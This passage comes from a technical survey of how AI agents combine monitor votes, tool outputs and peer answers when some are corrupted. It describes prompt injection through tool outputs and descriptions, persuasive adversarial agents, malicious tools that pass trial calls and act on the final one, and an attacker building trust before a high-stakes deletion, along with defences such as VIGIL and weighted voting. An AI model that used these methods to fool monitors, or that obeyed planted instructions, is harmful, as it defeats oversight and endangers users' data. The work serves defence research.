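*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) keeps a numerical limit but adapts it to correlated errors. It separates the b monitors that an attacker controls from those that follow the protocol and still judge wrongly. For the second group, it sets one limit, a, on how many approve the same bad action and another, r, on how many fail to support a good one, whether by rejecting it, timing out or giving an unusable answer. The paper proves that a single combiner has a safe and live threshold when n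 ≥ a + r + 2b + 1, the same inequality as Zanolini's.

Here, a and r have a different meaning. He and Yu define them as limits that the panel exceeds only with a small probability, such as 1%, and describe how to estimate them from tasks with known answers. The limits are low if errors are independent and higher if many monitors share a blind spot. They also prove that copies of a model cannot dilute a shared fault. If a fault makes every copy approve a bad action 1% of the time, and there are enough copies to reach the threshold, the risk stays at least 1% however many others the designer adds.

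They warn that limits estimated from ordinary tasks may not hold when an attacker chooses the tasks. Zanolini's results support this warning, because shared mistakes on ordinary tasks did not predict joint failures under attack. Numerical limits also don't account for which monitors fail together. On the three-by-three grid, a and r would both be 5, so the inequality would require 11 monitors, although nine are enough under the kernel rule.

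In a second proposal, *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) counts the fewest causes of failure, such as a stale data feed or a corrupted document, that could together affect enough monitors to authorize an action. If an action needs three approvals out of five, and one data feed supplies three of the monitors, that number is one. A designer can require it to be at least two before any action goes ahead.

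He and Yu prove that a panel of any size can have a count of one, and that adding monitors without raising the threshold never increases the count, because every group that could authorize an action before can still do so. They also prove that discovering a dependency the designer missed can lower the count but never raise it. For example, two monitors that query different services seem to have separate causes of failure until somebody notices that both services read the same database. He and Yu therefore recommend treating unknown dependencies as shared.

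The guarantee depends on a complete record of what each monitor relied on. He and Yu have tested the method only in simulation, using a vote that required two approvals out of three. A fault in shared evidence let through 97.3% of unsafe actions when the monitors were copies of one model, and 96.8% when they were three different models. Giving each monitor separate evidence reduced this to 6.7% in both cases. But the monitors were random number generators with preset chances of passing on a fault, so the results confirm that the program follows its assumptions and provide no evidence about real models.

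He and Yu have also published 120 test tasks for real models, including one about deleting a database copy that is still in use, but have not reported running any models on them. Zanolini's experiments provide some of the missing evidence. They found that sharing a source mattered far more than sharing a model family.

Counting causes still loses information that a list keeps. On the three-by-three grid, two causes, one bad family and one bad source, account for the five fooled monitors. Two causes could also account for the four correct monitors, which belong to two families, so the count is the same for both groups. In Zanolini's second experiment, a cause-counting rule approved an action unless a single family or a single source accounted for all the approvals. It blocked 5.2% of correct payments, fewer than the best vote but more than the two-source rule.

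Independent evidence can also cost more and take longer to collect. *Before Agents Act* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that needs two independent readings of how far a backup database lags behind the main one. Two monitoring services charge $0.01 each, but both get their data through the same relay, so a stalled relay makes both return the same outdated figure. Replacing one of them with a direct query to the database raises the total cost from $0.02 to $0.11, and the query takes two seconds instead of less than half a second.

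## Can a language model do the combining itself?

Secure state estimation assumes that the estimator can be trusted, but a language model receives the signals and the instructions for combining them in the same text. A corrupted signal can therefore change how the model combines the signals as well as the result.

### False values and planted instructions

Suppose two tools correctly count 940,000 records in the new copy, and an attacker makes a third tool return 1,000,000. Fixed code that computes the median will return 940,000, and a language model told to take the middle count should do the same.

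The attacker can instead add a line to the third tool's output with a false claim that the other two tools are out of date and an instruction to use only this count. If the model obeys, it returns the third tool's count regardless of what the other two report. Adding tools doesn't help, because the attacker can instruct the model to ignore 99 other tools as easily as two.

All the limits in the earlier sections come from properties of a fixed rule. A false value can bias the result only as far as the rule allows, but a planted instruction replaces the rule, so those limits no longer apply.

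*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* calls the underlying weakness "principal trust inversion". Tool outputs enter the text the agent uses for planning without any label showing how much to trust them, even though they come from the outside environment, the least trusted party involved. The survey finds that this weakness can explain every documented attack on tool use in the papers it covers.

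An attacker may be able to sway a language model without giving it a command. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) studies groups of language models that exchange opinions and finds that a single stubborn or persuasive member can dominate the group's conclusion. Models that give less weight to one another's messages are harder to manipulate, but they also have more trouble agreeing.

### Verifying an action before carrying it out

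*VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system meant to keep planted instructions from controlling what an agent does. The system lets the agent explore possible actions freely but checks each one before it takes effect.

1. Working only from the user's request, a language model writes a rough plan and a list of limits. For a travel booking, the limits might allow only travel tools and only payments to merchants.
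2. A model rewrites tool descriptions and results as neutral statements, removing commands and false urgency.
3. The agent proposes several possible courses of action without carrying any of them out.
4. A verifier, which is also a language model, checks whether each course of action respects the limits and is necessary for the user's request. If it rejects one, the agent tries another.

Lin and colleagues tested VIGIL on 959 attacks that reach the agent through its tools, in an environment with 496 tools. The table shows how often each kind of attack succeeded against two models, with and without VIGIL.

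| Attack | Qwen3-max | Qwen3-max with VIGIL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro with VIGIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command in a tool's description | 88.5% | 16.1% | 64.9% | 23.0% |
| False claim that another tool must run first | 71.2% | 1.1% | 69.6% | 1.6% |
| Falsely attractive tool description | 65.4% | 24.0% | 54.2% | 38.0% |
| Command in a tool's result | 75.4% | 0% | 56.6% | 0% |
| False error message recommending a malicious tool | 67.3% | 3.3% | 48.7% | 2.7% |
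| All attacks | 73.8% | 8.1% | 58.9% | 12.0% |

VIGIL stopped every command in a tool's result, but falsely attractive tool descriptions still succeeded in 24% and 38% of cases. Such a description might advertise a malicious tool as an improved file reader. This attack is more like a false value than a planted instruction, because the description contains no command to remove. The user's request may well require a file reader, so the verifier has little basis for rejecting the tool.

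The same limitation applies to the backup. VIGIL might remove a line telling the agent to skip its own check, but a false count of 1,000,000 contains no instruction to remove. The verifier would probably approve the deletion because the user asked for it. An agent therefore still needs a rule for combining the counts, even if nobody can plant an instruction in them.

Marking untrusted text gave much less protection. Lin and colleagues also tested Spotlighting, which puts markers around outside data so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. Attacks on Qwen3-max still succeeded 63.6% of the time, perhaps because the defense depends on the model using the markers correctly. When Lin and colleagues removed VIGIL's verifier but kept its other parts, the attack success rate rose from 8.1% to 45.1%. Removing only the step that rewrites tool text raised it to 24.2%.

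Agents using VIGIL still often fail to complete the user's task. Under attack, Qwen3-max with VIGIL completed the user's task and avoided the attacker's in only 27.5% of cases, up from 16.0% without it. When there was no attack, VIGIL lowered the share of tasks completed from 79.6% to 74.5% for Qwen3-max and from 65.3% to 40.8% for Gemini.

CaMeL, an earlier system, fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any data. It stopped all 949 attacks hidden in ordinary data such as emails, while about 0.3% succeeded against Qwen3-max with VIGIL. But CaMeL's planner still reads the tools' descriptions, and commands placed there succeeded 44.8% of the time. A fixed plan also can't adapt when a tool returns a false error. Under the attacks in the table, Qwen3-max with CaMeL completed only 11.7% of tasks.

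### Can language models agree on a number?

Even without planted instructions, a language model may not follow a rule reliably. Two experiments from 2026 tested this by asking a group of agents to agree on one number, a task that classical algorithms can solve.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a starting number between 0 and 50. In each round, every agent proposed a number to all the others with a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The run ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all the honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it. The agents had no reason to prefer any particular number.

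Across 600 runs with no adversary, only 41.6% succeeded. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 67.4% of runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Unlike a fixed algorithm, Qwen3-14B was also affected by the wording of the prompt. It succeeded in 75.4% of runs when the prompt did not mention adversaries, and in 59.1% when the prompt warned that there might be some, although there were none.

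Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four adversaries to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. A single adversary made the success rate collapse. Classical algorithms guarantee agreement with up to three adversaries in these groups, because 11 agents meet the 3f + 1 minimum of 10. The adversaries were also weaker than the theory allows, since they had to send the same message to everyone.

Most failed runs reached the time limit, and the agents rarely stopped on an invalid result, so the groups lost liveness more than safety. But the adversaries were told to prevent agreement, so the experiment provides little evidence about an attacker who wants the group to choose a particular number.

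*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested whether fixed code could help. Its groups had 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, and also had to agree on an integer from 0 to 50. Some adversaries pushed for high numbers and others for low ones. In the protected version, code applied the first step of the trimming filter by discarding the f largest and f smallest proposals. Each agent's model then saw the rest and chose its next proposal.

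The table shows how often all the honest agents agreed, over ten trials per setting. Temperature controls how random a model's output is.

| Temperature | Two adversaries | Two adversaries, trimmed | Four adversaries | Four adversaries, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Trimming also worked when the designer overestimated the number of adversaries. With six values removed from each end, the agents agreed in every trial, whether there were four adversaries, two or none. Without trimming, they agreed in 20%, 30% and 60% of trials, respectively. So a designer who knows only an upper limit on f can still use the filter for this task.

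The size of the improvement is uncertain. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%. The results without trimming also varied widely. With two adversaries at a temperature of 0.5, separate sets of ten trials gave rates from 10% to 70%, although some sets allowed more rounds. The main experiment used 30 trials per setting, and its trimmed groups also agreed almost every time.

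The adversaries were also easy to filter out, because they proposed extreme values, which trimming removes, and didn't know that the honest agents were using a filter. This may explain why trimming kept working with more adversaries than the 3f + 1 condition allows. Anand and Pappas note that an adversary could evade the filter by proposing numbers within the honest agents' range.

The task had no right answer, so the experiment measured agreement, not accuracy. Fifteen agents that all settled on the same false record count would pass. The code also accounts for much of the agreement. With no adversaries, it removes six values from each end, which leaves about three of the 15 proposals for the model to choose from. If every agent receives the same proposals, code that returns their median produces agreement in one round without a model.

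### Trimming answers in a network

Lee and colleagues extend trimming from numbers to complete answers. As the first section described, each agent scores its neighbours' answers and discards up to f of those that score below its own, starting with the lowest. The agent's model then uses the remaining answers to revise its own. The experiments repeated this for six rounds, which takes 91 model calls per question with seven agents.

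The guarantee is that, if at most f of a reliable agent's neighbours are corrupted, every answer the agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent, including itself. The reasoning is the same as for the lower end of the trimming filter. But the model can give a false answer a high score, so the agent may still keep it.

The network must also have enough connections that discarding answers doesn't cut some agents off from the rest. Lee and colleagues require it to be "(f + 1)-robust", meaning that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with at least f + 1 neighbours outside its own group. Even after every agent ignores up to f neighbours, at least one agent's information can still reach all the others, directly or through other agents.

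Suppose six agents form two groups of three, with every agent connected to the others in its group and to one agent in the other group. Each agent has only one neighbour outside its group, so the network fails the condition even for f = 1. Each agent might discard its only message from the other group, and the two groups could then settle on different answers. Even the most robust network possible, in which every agent is connected to every other, meets the condition only when n is at least 2f + 1.

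Lee and colleagues tested four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary, all connected to one another, on 100 competition mathematics problems. Under the earlier method, which trusts stated confidence, average accuracy fell from 52.7% before the discussion to 42.3% after. Under their own method it held steady, at 53.7% before and 54.1% after. The majority answer among the honest agents was right on 78% of problems under their method and 49% under the earlier one.

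A test with a stronger model shows that discussion can make honest agents less accurate. Before discussion, four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol answered every problem from another mathematics competition correctly, while three adversaries always answered wrongly. After six rounds of discussion, the honest agents' accuracy was 10% under the earlier method and 93% under Lee and colleagues' method. If fixed code had taken a majority vote on the initial answers, it would have been right every time, by four votes to three.

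The adversaries in these tests replayed a weak model's answers and claimed full confidence in them, but did not try to influence the scoring. An agent's model scores all its neighbours' answers in one prompt, so an instruction planted in one answer might lower the scores of the others. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Persuasion from Within* that an adversary trained to persuade cut agreement in a similar number game from 46% to 14%. Trimming raised agreement only to 23%, and Lee and colleagues' method left it at 14%.

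### Taking the median of evaluators' scores

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which models judge answers but code combines their judgments. Several worker models answer a question independently. Separate evaluator models then give each answer five marks from 0 to 20, one each for avoiding factual contradictions, invented facts, departures from the instructions, departures from the context, and faulty logic. For each answer, code takes the geometric median of the evaluators' sets of marks and adds up the five marks in that median. It then selects the answer with the highest total.

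DecentLLMs chose the right answer to 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions. Jo and Park estimate that systems in which one agent proposes an answer and the others vote on it would score 64 if they needed two-thirds of the votes and 50 if they needed a majority. These estimates come from a simplified model, which assumes that the proposed answer is the one ranked about a third or halfway down the evaluators' list. The comparison shows that the evaluators' favourite is right more often than an answer further down the list, but not that evaluators do better than code that counts how many workers chose each option.

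Jo and Park tested corrupted evaluators on a single question. The corrupted evaluators gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to every other answer. With eight honest evaluators, the system still chose a correct answer with up to six corrupted ones, but it chose the bad answer with seven.

Seven corrupted evaluators out of 15 are still a minority, although Jo and Park treat seven as beyond the geometric median's limit. The breakdown point guarantees that a minority can't move the median arbitrarily far, but a smaller shift can still change which answer ranks first, especially when honest evaluators disagree. By Minsker's formula, the possible error is about 1.5 times the spread of the honest marks with six corrupted evaluators, and about 2.1 times with seven.

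The honest evaluators disagreed widely, giving one correct answer totals from 19 to 100. That answer's combined score was 55.6, while a wrong answer scored 83.0. The bad answer was easy to spot because Jo and Park had created it by inserting advertisements and changing numbers. All the evaluators also read the same answers, so a persuasive one could mislead many of them at once, just as a false record could mislead several monitors that read it.

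### Choosing an answer without reading it

*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) tested how well several combiners resist answers written to mislead them. In each test, ten agents answered part of a larger task, and an attacker controlled two of them. The combiners included DecentLLMs and a language model that summarized all ten answers. An attacker who knew the honest answers, the aggregation rule and the combining model could make such systems fail on up to 100% of tasks. An attacker who knew none of these still caused wrong final answers in 61% of news tasks when a language model summarized the answers.

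The proposed alternative, SecMAS, combines the answers with fixed code. It turns each answer into an embedding, adds up the answer's similarity to the n − f − 2 answers most like it, and picks the answer with the highest total. With ten agents and f = 2, each total covers the six most similar answers, so two corrupted answers that match each other must still resemble honest ones to win. A planted instruction can change the embedding of its own answer, but it can't make the code ignore the others. Attacks on SecMAS almost never succeeded, even when the attacker knew the rule and designed the answers to beat it.

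The proven guarantee is weaker than these results. Suppose every honest answer has a similarity above 1 − ε to the correct one, where 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. Wang and colleagues prove that the chosen answer then has a similarity above 1 − C²ε, where

C = 1 + 2√((n − f − 2) / (n − 2f − 1))

For ten agents and f = 2, C² is about 10.2. If the honest answers all have a similarity of at least 0.95, the chosen answer is guaranteed a similarity of only about 0.49, so its meaning may differ. The guarantee also depends on honest answers being alike, but Xu and colleagues found that honest explanations can differ from one another more than a typical attack does. Because SecMAS selects one existing answer, it can't combine facts from several incomplete ones.

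### When the minority is right

Fixed rules that favour the majority reject some correct answers even when nobody is attacking. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) examined 1,754 questions that three language models had debated. The models split two to one on 686 of them, and the dissenter was right on 175 of those, so a majority vote rejected a correct answer on 10% of all the questions.

A model that reads the arguments can sometimes recover a correct answer that wrong answers have outvoted. In tests reported in *PoTRE* (2026), a model that combined the candidate answers did so in 22% to 41% of such cases. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes a model trained specifically to combine several solutions into one.

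The gain depends on how the model judges. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared a judge model asked to pick the best answer with an auditing system that examined the points where the agents' reasoning diverged. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, the judge chose the right answer 6.7% of the time and the auditing system 65.4%. When the majority was right, the judge agreed with it 89.6% of the time and the auditing system 97.3%.

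Applied to the 686 split questions, these rates imply that the simple judge would rescue about 12 correct minority answers but overturn about 53 correct majority answers, while the auditing system would rescue about 114 and overturn about 14. This assumes that the majority was right whenever the dissenter was wrong. On a different set of competition problems, the simple judge rescued 72.7% of correct minority answers, so a designer would have to measure these rates on the agent's own tasks.

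None of these calculations includes an attacker. A combiner that lets one good argument outweigh two votes may also let one corrupted signal outweigh two honest ones. The risk is smaller in mathematics, where the combiner can check each step of an argument. In the backup example, the model can't tell from the text alone whether a tool is right that the other two counts are out of date. It has to get new evidence, and until it does, it should give the claim no more weight than it gives the tool that made it.

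### Dividing the work between code and model

When signals share a format, such as record counts or approvals, fixed code combines them better than a language model does. The code applies the same rule whatever the signals contain, and the guarantees in the earlier sections hold for it. A language model adds little here, and the agreement experiments suggest it may not follow even a simple rule consistently.

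When signals have no common format, a model has to interpret them, but it can read each document or tool output separately, as in RobustRAG, and fill in fixed fields for code to combine. This approach fails when the answer depends on facts from several documents.

A model is also useful for investigating disagreements. If one tool returns 1,000,000 records and two return 999,990, code can only report the mismatch or take the median. A model might suspect that the first tool has counted ten duplicates and run a query to check. A planted instruction may mislead the model into wasting a query or overlooking a problem, but code still makes the final decision. This protection works only if the model can't delete anything itself or choose which readings the code receives.

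Giving the model a vote alongside the tools can make the decision less secure. Suppose code allows the deletion only if at least two of the three tools report a complete copy. This rule is safe and live with one corrupted tool. If the designer adds a fourth vote from a model that has read all three outputs, an instruction planted in one tool's output can corrupt both that tool's vote and the model's. An incomplete copy could then get two votes for deletion, and a complete copy could get as few as two, so no vote threshold is both safe and live.

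## Can an agent learn which sources to trust?

The rules in the earlier sections don't use the results of the agent's past decisions. The log-odds weights for monitors, for example, came from a fixed set of tests. An agent that uses the same tools and monitors thousands of times can also record which ones were right and update its weights after every decision to favor them.

### Halving the weight after each error

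*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) analyses a simple way to learn which sources to trust on yes-or-no questions. *Learning from Experts* (Charikar, 2013) describes the method as follows.

1. Every source starts with a weight of 1.
2. For each question, the algorithm adds up the weights of the sources on each side and follows the heavier side.
3. When the correct answer becomes known, it halves the weight of every source that was wrong.

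If there are n sources and the best of them makes m errors, the number of errors M that the algorithm makes is at most

M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ n)

The proof compares the total weight with the weight of the best source. The total starts at n. Whenever the algorithm makes an error, the sources that were wrong hold at least half the weight, so halving their weights removes at least a quarter of the total. After the algorithm makes M errors, the total is at most n × (3/4)ᴹ. The best source, after m errors, has weight (1/2)ᵐ. This cannot exceed the total, so (1/2)ᵐ ≤ n × (3/4)ᴹ, and solving for M gives the bound.

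If there are eight sources and the best one errs five times, the bound is 2.41 × (5 + 3), or about 19.3. The agent therefore makes at most 19 errors, however many questions it answers.

The bound requires only one good source. If an attacker controls seven of the eight sources and the eighth is always right, the agent makes at most seven errors, while an ordinary majority vote could be wrong every time. This is consistent with the earlier rule that fewer than half the signals may be corrupted, because that rule is for an agent that must get every decision right. Weighted majority has to make some errors to learn which sources to trust.

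A harsher version removes a source after one error. With n sources, the agent then makes at most log₂ n errors, or three with eight sources, but only if one source is always right. If every source errs, the agent eventually has none left.

A randomized version follows one source, chosen with probability proportional to its weight. In the example, it makes at most about 11 errors on average if the attacker cannot predict the random choice. A gentler penalty works better over long periods. If the best of eight sources errs 100 times, multiplying weights by 3/4 instead of 1/2 limits the expected number of errors to about 123, compared with a limit of 248 for the original algorithm.

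The best source may also change, for example if an attacker takes over a tool that used to be reliable. Littlestone and Warmuth keep every weight at or above a small minimum, so that a source with a poor record can regain influence quickly. Each change of best source adds a number of errors roughly proportional to log n. Unlike the sensor theorem, their method allows the set of corrupted sources to change.

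All these versions require the agent to learn the correct answer afterwards, and often it never does. If it deletes an old backup while the new copy is incomplete, the mistake may go unnoticed until someone needs a missing record.

How an agent uses its sources also affects what it learns about them. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested seven language models on 324 simulated tasks with unreliable partners and known costs. In one task, two advisers each recommend a shipping route. Reserving both routes has a slightly lower expected cost in the first round than relying on one adviser (1.837 versus 1.860), but it shows only whether at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which lowers the expected cost over three rounds from 9.282 to 8.681. In 15 tasks with this kind of trade-off, GPT-5.6 Sol always chose the more informative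 first action, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never did.

### Learning from disagreement

When an agent isn't told the correct answer, disagreement between sources can still provide some evidence about which ones to trust. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) uses this evidence in its Multi-Agent Trust Estimator (MATE). In the paper's simulations, vehicles and roadside sensors at a city junction report the objects they detect to a trusted central computer, which combines the reports into one map.

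The computer first uses each sensor's laser scan to work out what that sensor should have been able to detect, given the buildings and vehicles blocking its view. A sensor gains trust by reporting objects that other trusted sensors also detect. It loses trust if it misses a trusted object in plain view, or reports an object that other sensors should have detected but did not.

MATE estimates a sensor's trust as α / (α + β), where α measures the evidence for the sensor and β the evidence against it. Each observation has a value v, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), and a confidence c. MATE adds c × v to α and c × (1 − v) to β. It can also multiply the addition to β by a constant when v is low, so that a sensor loses trust faster than it gains it.

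Suppose a sensor starts with α = β = 1, and ten observations with v = 0.9 and c = 1 raise its trust from 0.50 to 0.83. One observation with v = 0.1 would then lower it only to 0.78. If MATE gives negative evidence nine times the weight, the same observation lowers trust back to 0.50. Trust can also drift back towards its starting value between observations, so that old evidence counts for less.

The computer then scales each sensor's influence by its trust. In the simplest setting, a report that would move a car's estimated position by 2 m at full trust moves it by only 0.2 m at a trust of 0.1. The computer also flags objects with low trust.

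In a test where an attack corrupted one of four sensors, MATE removed 94% of the extra error. The error measure combines wrong positions, missing objects and false objects. When the attack corrupted two sensors, it raised their error from about 1.2 to more than 7. MATE cut that error by 76% on average, to near its normal level.

The second result is surprising because half the sensors were corrupted, but their false objects moved at random, so the two corrupted sensors were unlikely to confirm each other's reports. Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that a false object is harder to identify if several corrupted sensors report it, unless some of the sensors that disagree are strongly trusted. MATE doesn't need feedback, but it is also vulnerable to coordinated false values.

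Trust estimates also take time to adjust. *Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed Aerial Autonomy* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) tested the method on 25 simulated drones, some of which began reporting false objects after 1.5 seconds of normal behaviour. Accuracy dropped at first whether or not trust estimates were used, but with them it then returned almost to normal. An agent using this method could make a harmful mistake, such as deleting a backup, before accuracy recovers.

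Language models can also judge sources by their past answers. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models five earlier rounds of answers from four other models. Each model had to summarize how reliable those four were before seeing their answers to a new question. The strongest models identified the reliable source more than 85% of the time. When three of the four sources gave deliberately wrong answers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 100% on a set of 40 science questions, compared with 90% when it answered alone.

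This reliance on past answers reduced Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by more than 40% when the reliable source gave a wrong answer and an unreliable one gave the right answer. In a similar test, small models that had not learned to use the record lost at most 11 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit trust in a source that becomes compromised later.

### Probing a tool before an important call

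*Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies malicious tools that seem normal while an agent tries them out and do harm only on the final call. Its benchmark contains 1,970 episodes adapted from existing tests of tool-using agents. The agent makes three trial calls, in which it looks at an ordinary response, checks that object names and checksums (short codes that reveal changes to data) match, and tests the tool for consistency in a sandbox. It then proposes a final call.

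In one episode, a web search tool does harm only if the final call exports results with cross-checking and citations turned off. A matched safe episode has the same task and interface, but these safeguards stay on.

Yan and colleagues' defence, VISTA-Guard, uses a separate language model to estimate the risk of the final call. Software first counts the mismatches, wrong object names, warnings and similar signs in the trial calls. The model, which they trained on other episodes from the benchmark, takes these counts and the details of the final call as input. The software blocks the call if the estimated risk is above a threshold.

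Each defence starts with 100 points and loses 2 for each percent of harmful calls it allows and 1.5 for each percent of safe calls it blocks, with a minimum score of 0. The table shows average scores over five rounds of testing.

| Defence | Harmful calls allowed | Safe calls blocked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Guard with Mistral-7B | 4.2% | 5.0% | 84.2 |
| VISTA-Guard with Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 18.8% | 62.6 |
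| Simple word-frequency classifier, same input | 9.1% | 17.7% | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.4 judging the full record | 22.2% | 80.4% | 0 |
| ToolShield or GuardAgent, two existing defences | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The comparison favours VISTA-Guard and the word-frequency classifier because only they were trained on this kind of attack. On tools from outside the benchmark, VISTA-Guard scored 56.9 and the classifier 50.3. VISTA-Guard allowed only 2.4% of the harmful calls to these tools but blocked 25.5% of the safe ones.

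The scorer needs both the record of trial calls and the final call. With Llama-3.1-8B, using only the trial calls reduced the score from 62.6 to 22.6. Using only the final call reduced it to 0, because the scorer then blocked 89% of safe calls.

This dependence on the record is a serious weakness, because the record helps only if the tool shows signs of trouble during the trials. In one example from Yan and colleagues, a malicious document editor had returned wrong checksums in two of its three trials. A more careful attacker could make the tool pass every trial, so that its record looked the same as a safe tool's. The benchmark does not include attackers who adapt to the defence in this way.

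More trials help only if they reveal signs of corruption, so no number of them can expose a tool that behaves perfectly until the final call. In a separate test on 170 episodes, GPT-5.4 allowed every final call after one or two trials. After three, it blocked 56% of harmful calls and 29% of safe ones. Its score was highest after six trials, at 38.2.

### A good record on cheap decisions

Suppose an agent has used eight tools for thousands of routine record counts, where each error costs $1. It must now decide whether to delete data, which would cost $1 million if the new copy is incomplete. An attacker controls one tool and has let it answer every routine question correctly. The other seven are uncorrupted, but each has made five errors, perhaps by reading old data.

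Under weighted majority, the corrupted tool still has a weight of 1, while the seven honest tools have a weight of 1/32 each, or 7/32 combined. The corrupted tool can therefore approve the deletion even if all the others correctly oppose it. With equal votes, it would have lost seven to one, so learning from routine decisions has made the attack possible.

The error bound still holds. The corrupted tool is now the best source, with one error, so the agent makes at most nine errors in total. The bound does not limit how much harm any one error can do.

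A designer can make each penalty depend on the size of the loss an error causes, and the bound then applies to the total loss. But the losses allowed during learning grow with the largest loss a single error can cause. With eight sources and a weight that halves after an error of that size, the randomized algorithm's limit on expected losses includes a term of about 4.2 times that largest loss. If one error can cost $1 million, the guarantee still allows more than $4 million in expected losses.

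Statistics from low-stakes decisions have the same limitation. If a tool has answered 1,000 questions without an error, its error rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but this bound applies to the next question only if the tool behaves the same way on it, and an attacker can make sure it doesn't. Rapidly lowering trust, as MATE does, doesn't solve this either, because trust falls only after the first false report.

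### Audits, capped weights and trusted sources

An audit compares a tool's answer with evidence that the attacker does not control. Auditing routine decisions finds nothing if the tool gives false answers only on important ones, so the agent has to audit important decisions too, before it acts. If it audits a random 20% of them, an average of four false answers (0.8/0.2) go undetected before the first detection. That may be tolerable for moderate payments, but the agent should always audit a deletion that would ruin the company.

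Random audits work better when an attacker who controls the tool cannot tell which queries matter. Suppose an agent sends the same count query 100 times, and only one of the answers will decide a deletion. An attacker who returns one false count without knowing which answer matters has a 1% chance of affecting the deletion. If the false count is one of the other 99, an audit could expose the tool with little harm done. The agent loses this advantage if it reveals the purpose of a query.

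Language models may not be good at deciding when to audit. In 32 of Chu and Huang's tasks, no audit was worth its price, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one task, an audit cost 0.30 and reduced expected losses by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models bought it. In 42 other tasks, an audit was worthwhile, but Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped it in eight. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better, making the best choice at every step in 314 of the 324 tasks. But the models knew the costs and the rules governing their partners' reliability, whereas an agent doesn't know how likely an attack is. Requiring an audit whenever the potential loss exceeds a fixed threshold avoids relying on the model's judgment.

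Capping the difference between weights also limits how much influence a corrupted tool can gain from a good record. If every weight stays between a floor w and 1, f corrupted tools cannot outvote the n − f honest ones as long as f is less than w × (n − f). The table applies this to eight tools, assuming the honest ones all answer the important question correctly.

| Lowest weight allowed | Corrupted tools tolerated out of eight |
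|---|---|
| 1 (equal votes) | 3 |
| 1/2 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 0 |

A high floor weakens the original guarantee. With a floor of 1/4, seven tools that are always wrong keep a combined weight of 1.75 and outvote one perfect tool every time. A designer could use uncapped weights for routine decisions, where the agent can learn from errors without much harm, and equal votes for high-stakes ones.

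Regardless of a source's record, a designer can also trust it because an attacker cannot reach it, as with the protected counters in Al-Eryani's phone network. In MATE, this source could start with α = 99 and β = 1, while an unknown source starts with 1 and 1. Hallyburton and Pajic argue that a few highly trusted sources could outweigh many unknown ones, which would remove the need for an honest majority, but leave a full test to future work.

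In the backup example, the trusted source could be a fixed program that compares every record in the two copies through its own protected connection. If the agent can delete the old backup only with this program's approval, the decision is safe even if an attacker controls all the other tools. The program's results also provide the feedback that weighted majority needs. But a fault in the program could block a good deletion.

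Hallyburton and Pajic warn that inaccurate starting trust can seriously weaken detection, particularly when few sources observe the same thing. With the weighting in the earlier example, one bad observation reduced an ordinary sensor's trust from 0.83 to 0.50. The same observation would reduce the trust of a source that started with α = 99 and β = 1 only from 0.99 to 0.92.

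## How can an agent act safely without knowing which source is false?

Track records take time to build, and an attacker can exploit them. Sometimes an agent doesn't have to judge its sources, because one action is safe whichever of them is false. If one tool reports 20 GB of free disk space, another reports 50 GB, and at least one of them is right, a 10 GB file will fit. An agent can therefore need less information to choose a safe action than to find the true state.

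### Listing every plausible state

A state is plausible if it fits at least n − f of the n signals, where f is the maximum number that could be corrupted. An estimator lists the plausible states by finding the states that fit every signal in each possible group of n − f signals, then combining the results. If at most f signals are corrupted, the true state is always on the list, because at least one group contains only uncorrupted signals.

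In the earlier example of a vehicle with two position sensors, three velocity sensors and f = 1, the last position readings were 20 m and 70 m. Leaving out either position sensor gives the position reading of the other. Leaving out a velocity sensor keeps both position sensors, which contradict each other, so no state fits the remaining readings. The vehicle is therefore at 20 m or 70 m, and its speed is 10 m/s in both cases.

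*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) proves that this procedure finds every plausible state of a linear system and no others. The number of plausible states is finite if the system is f-sparse observable; otherwise, some attacks leave infinitely many.

For a record count that nobody is changing, the list is easy to compute. A count is plausible if at least n − f tools report it.

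### Inputs that keep every plausible state safe

Control engineers often enforce safety with a control barrier function, h, which measures how far a state is from danger. It is positive inside the safe range, zero at the edge and negative outside. At each step, the controller must choose an input that satisfies

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state)

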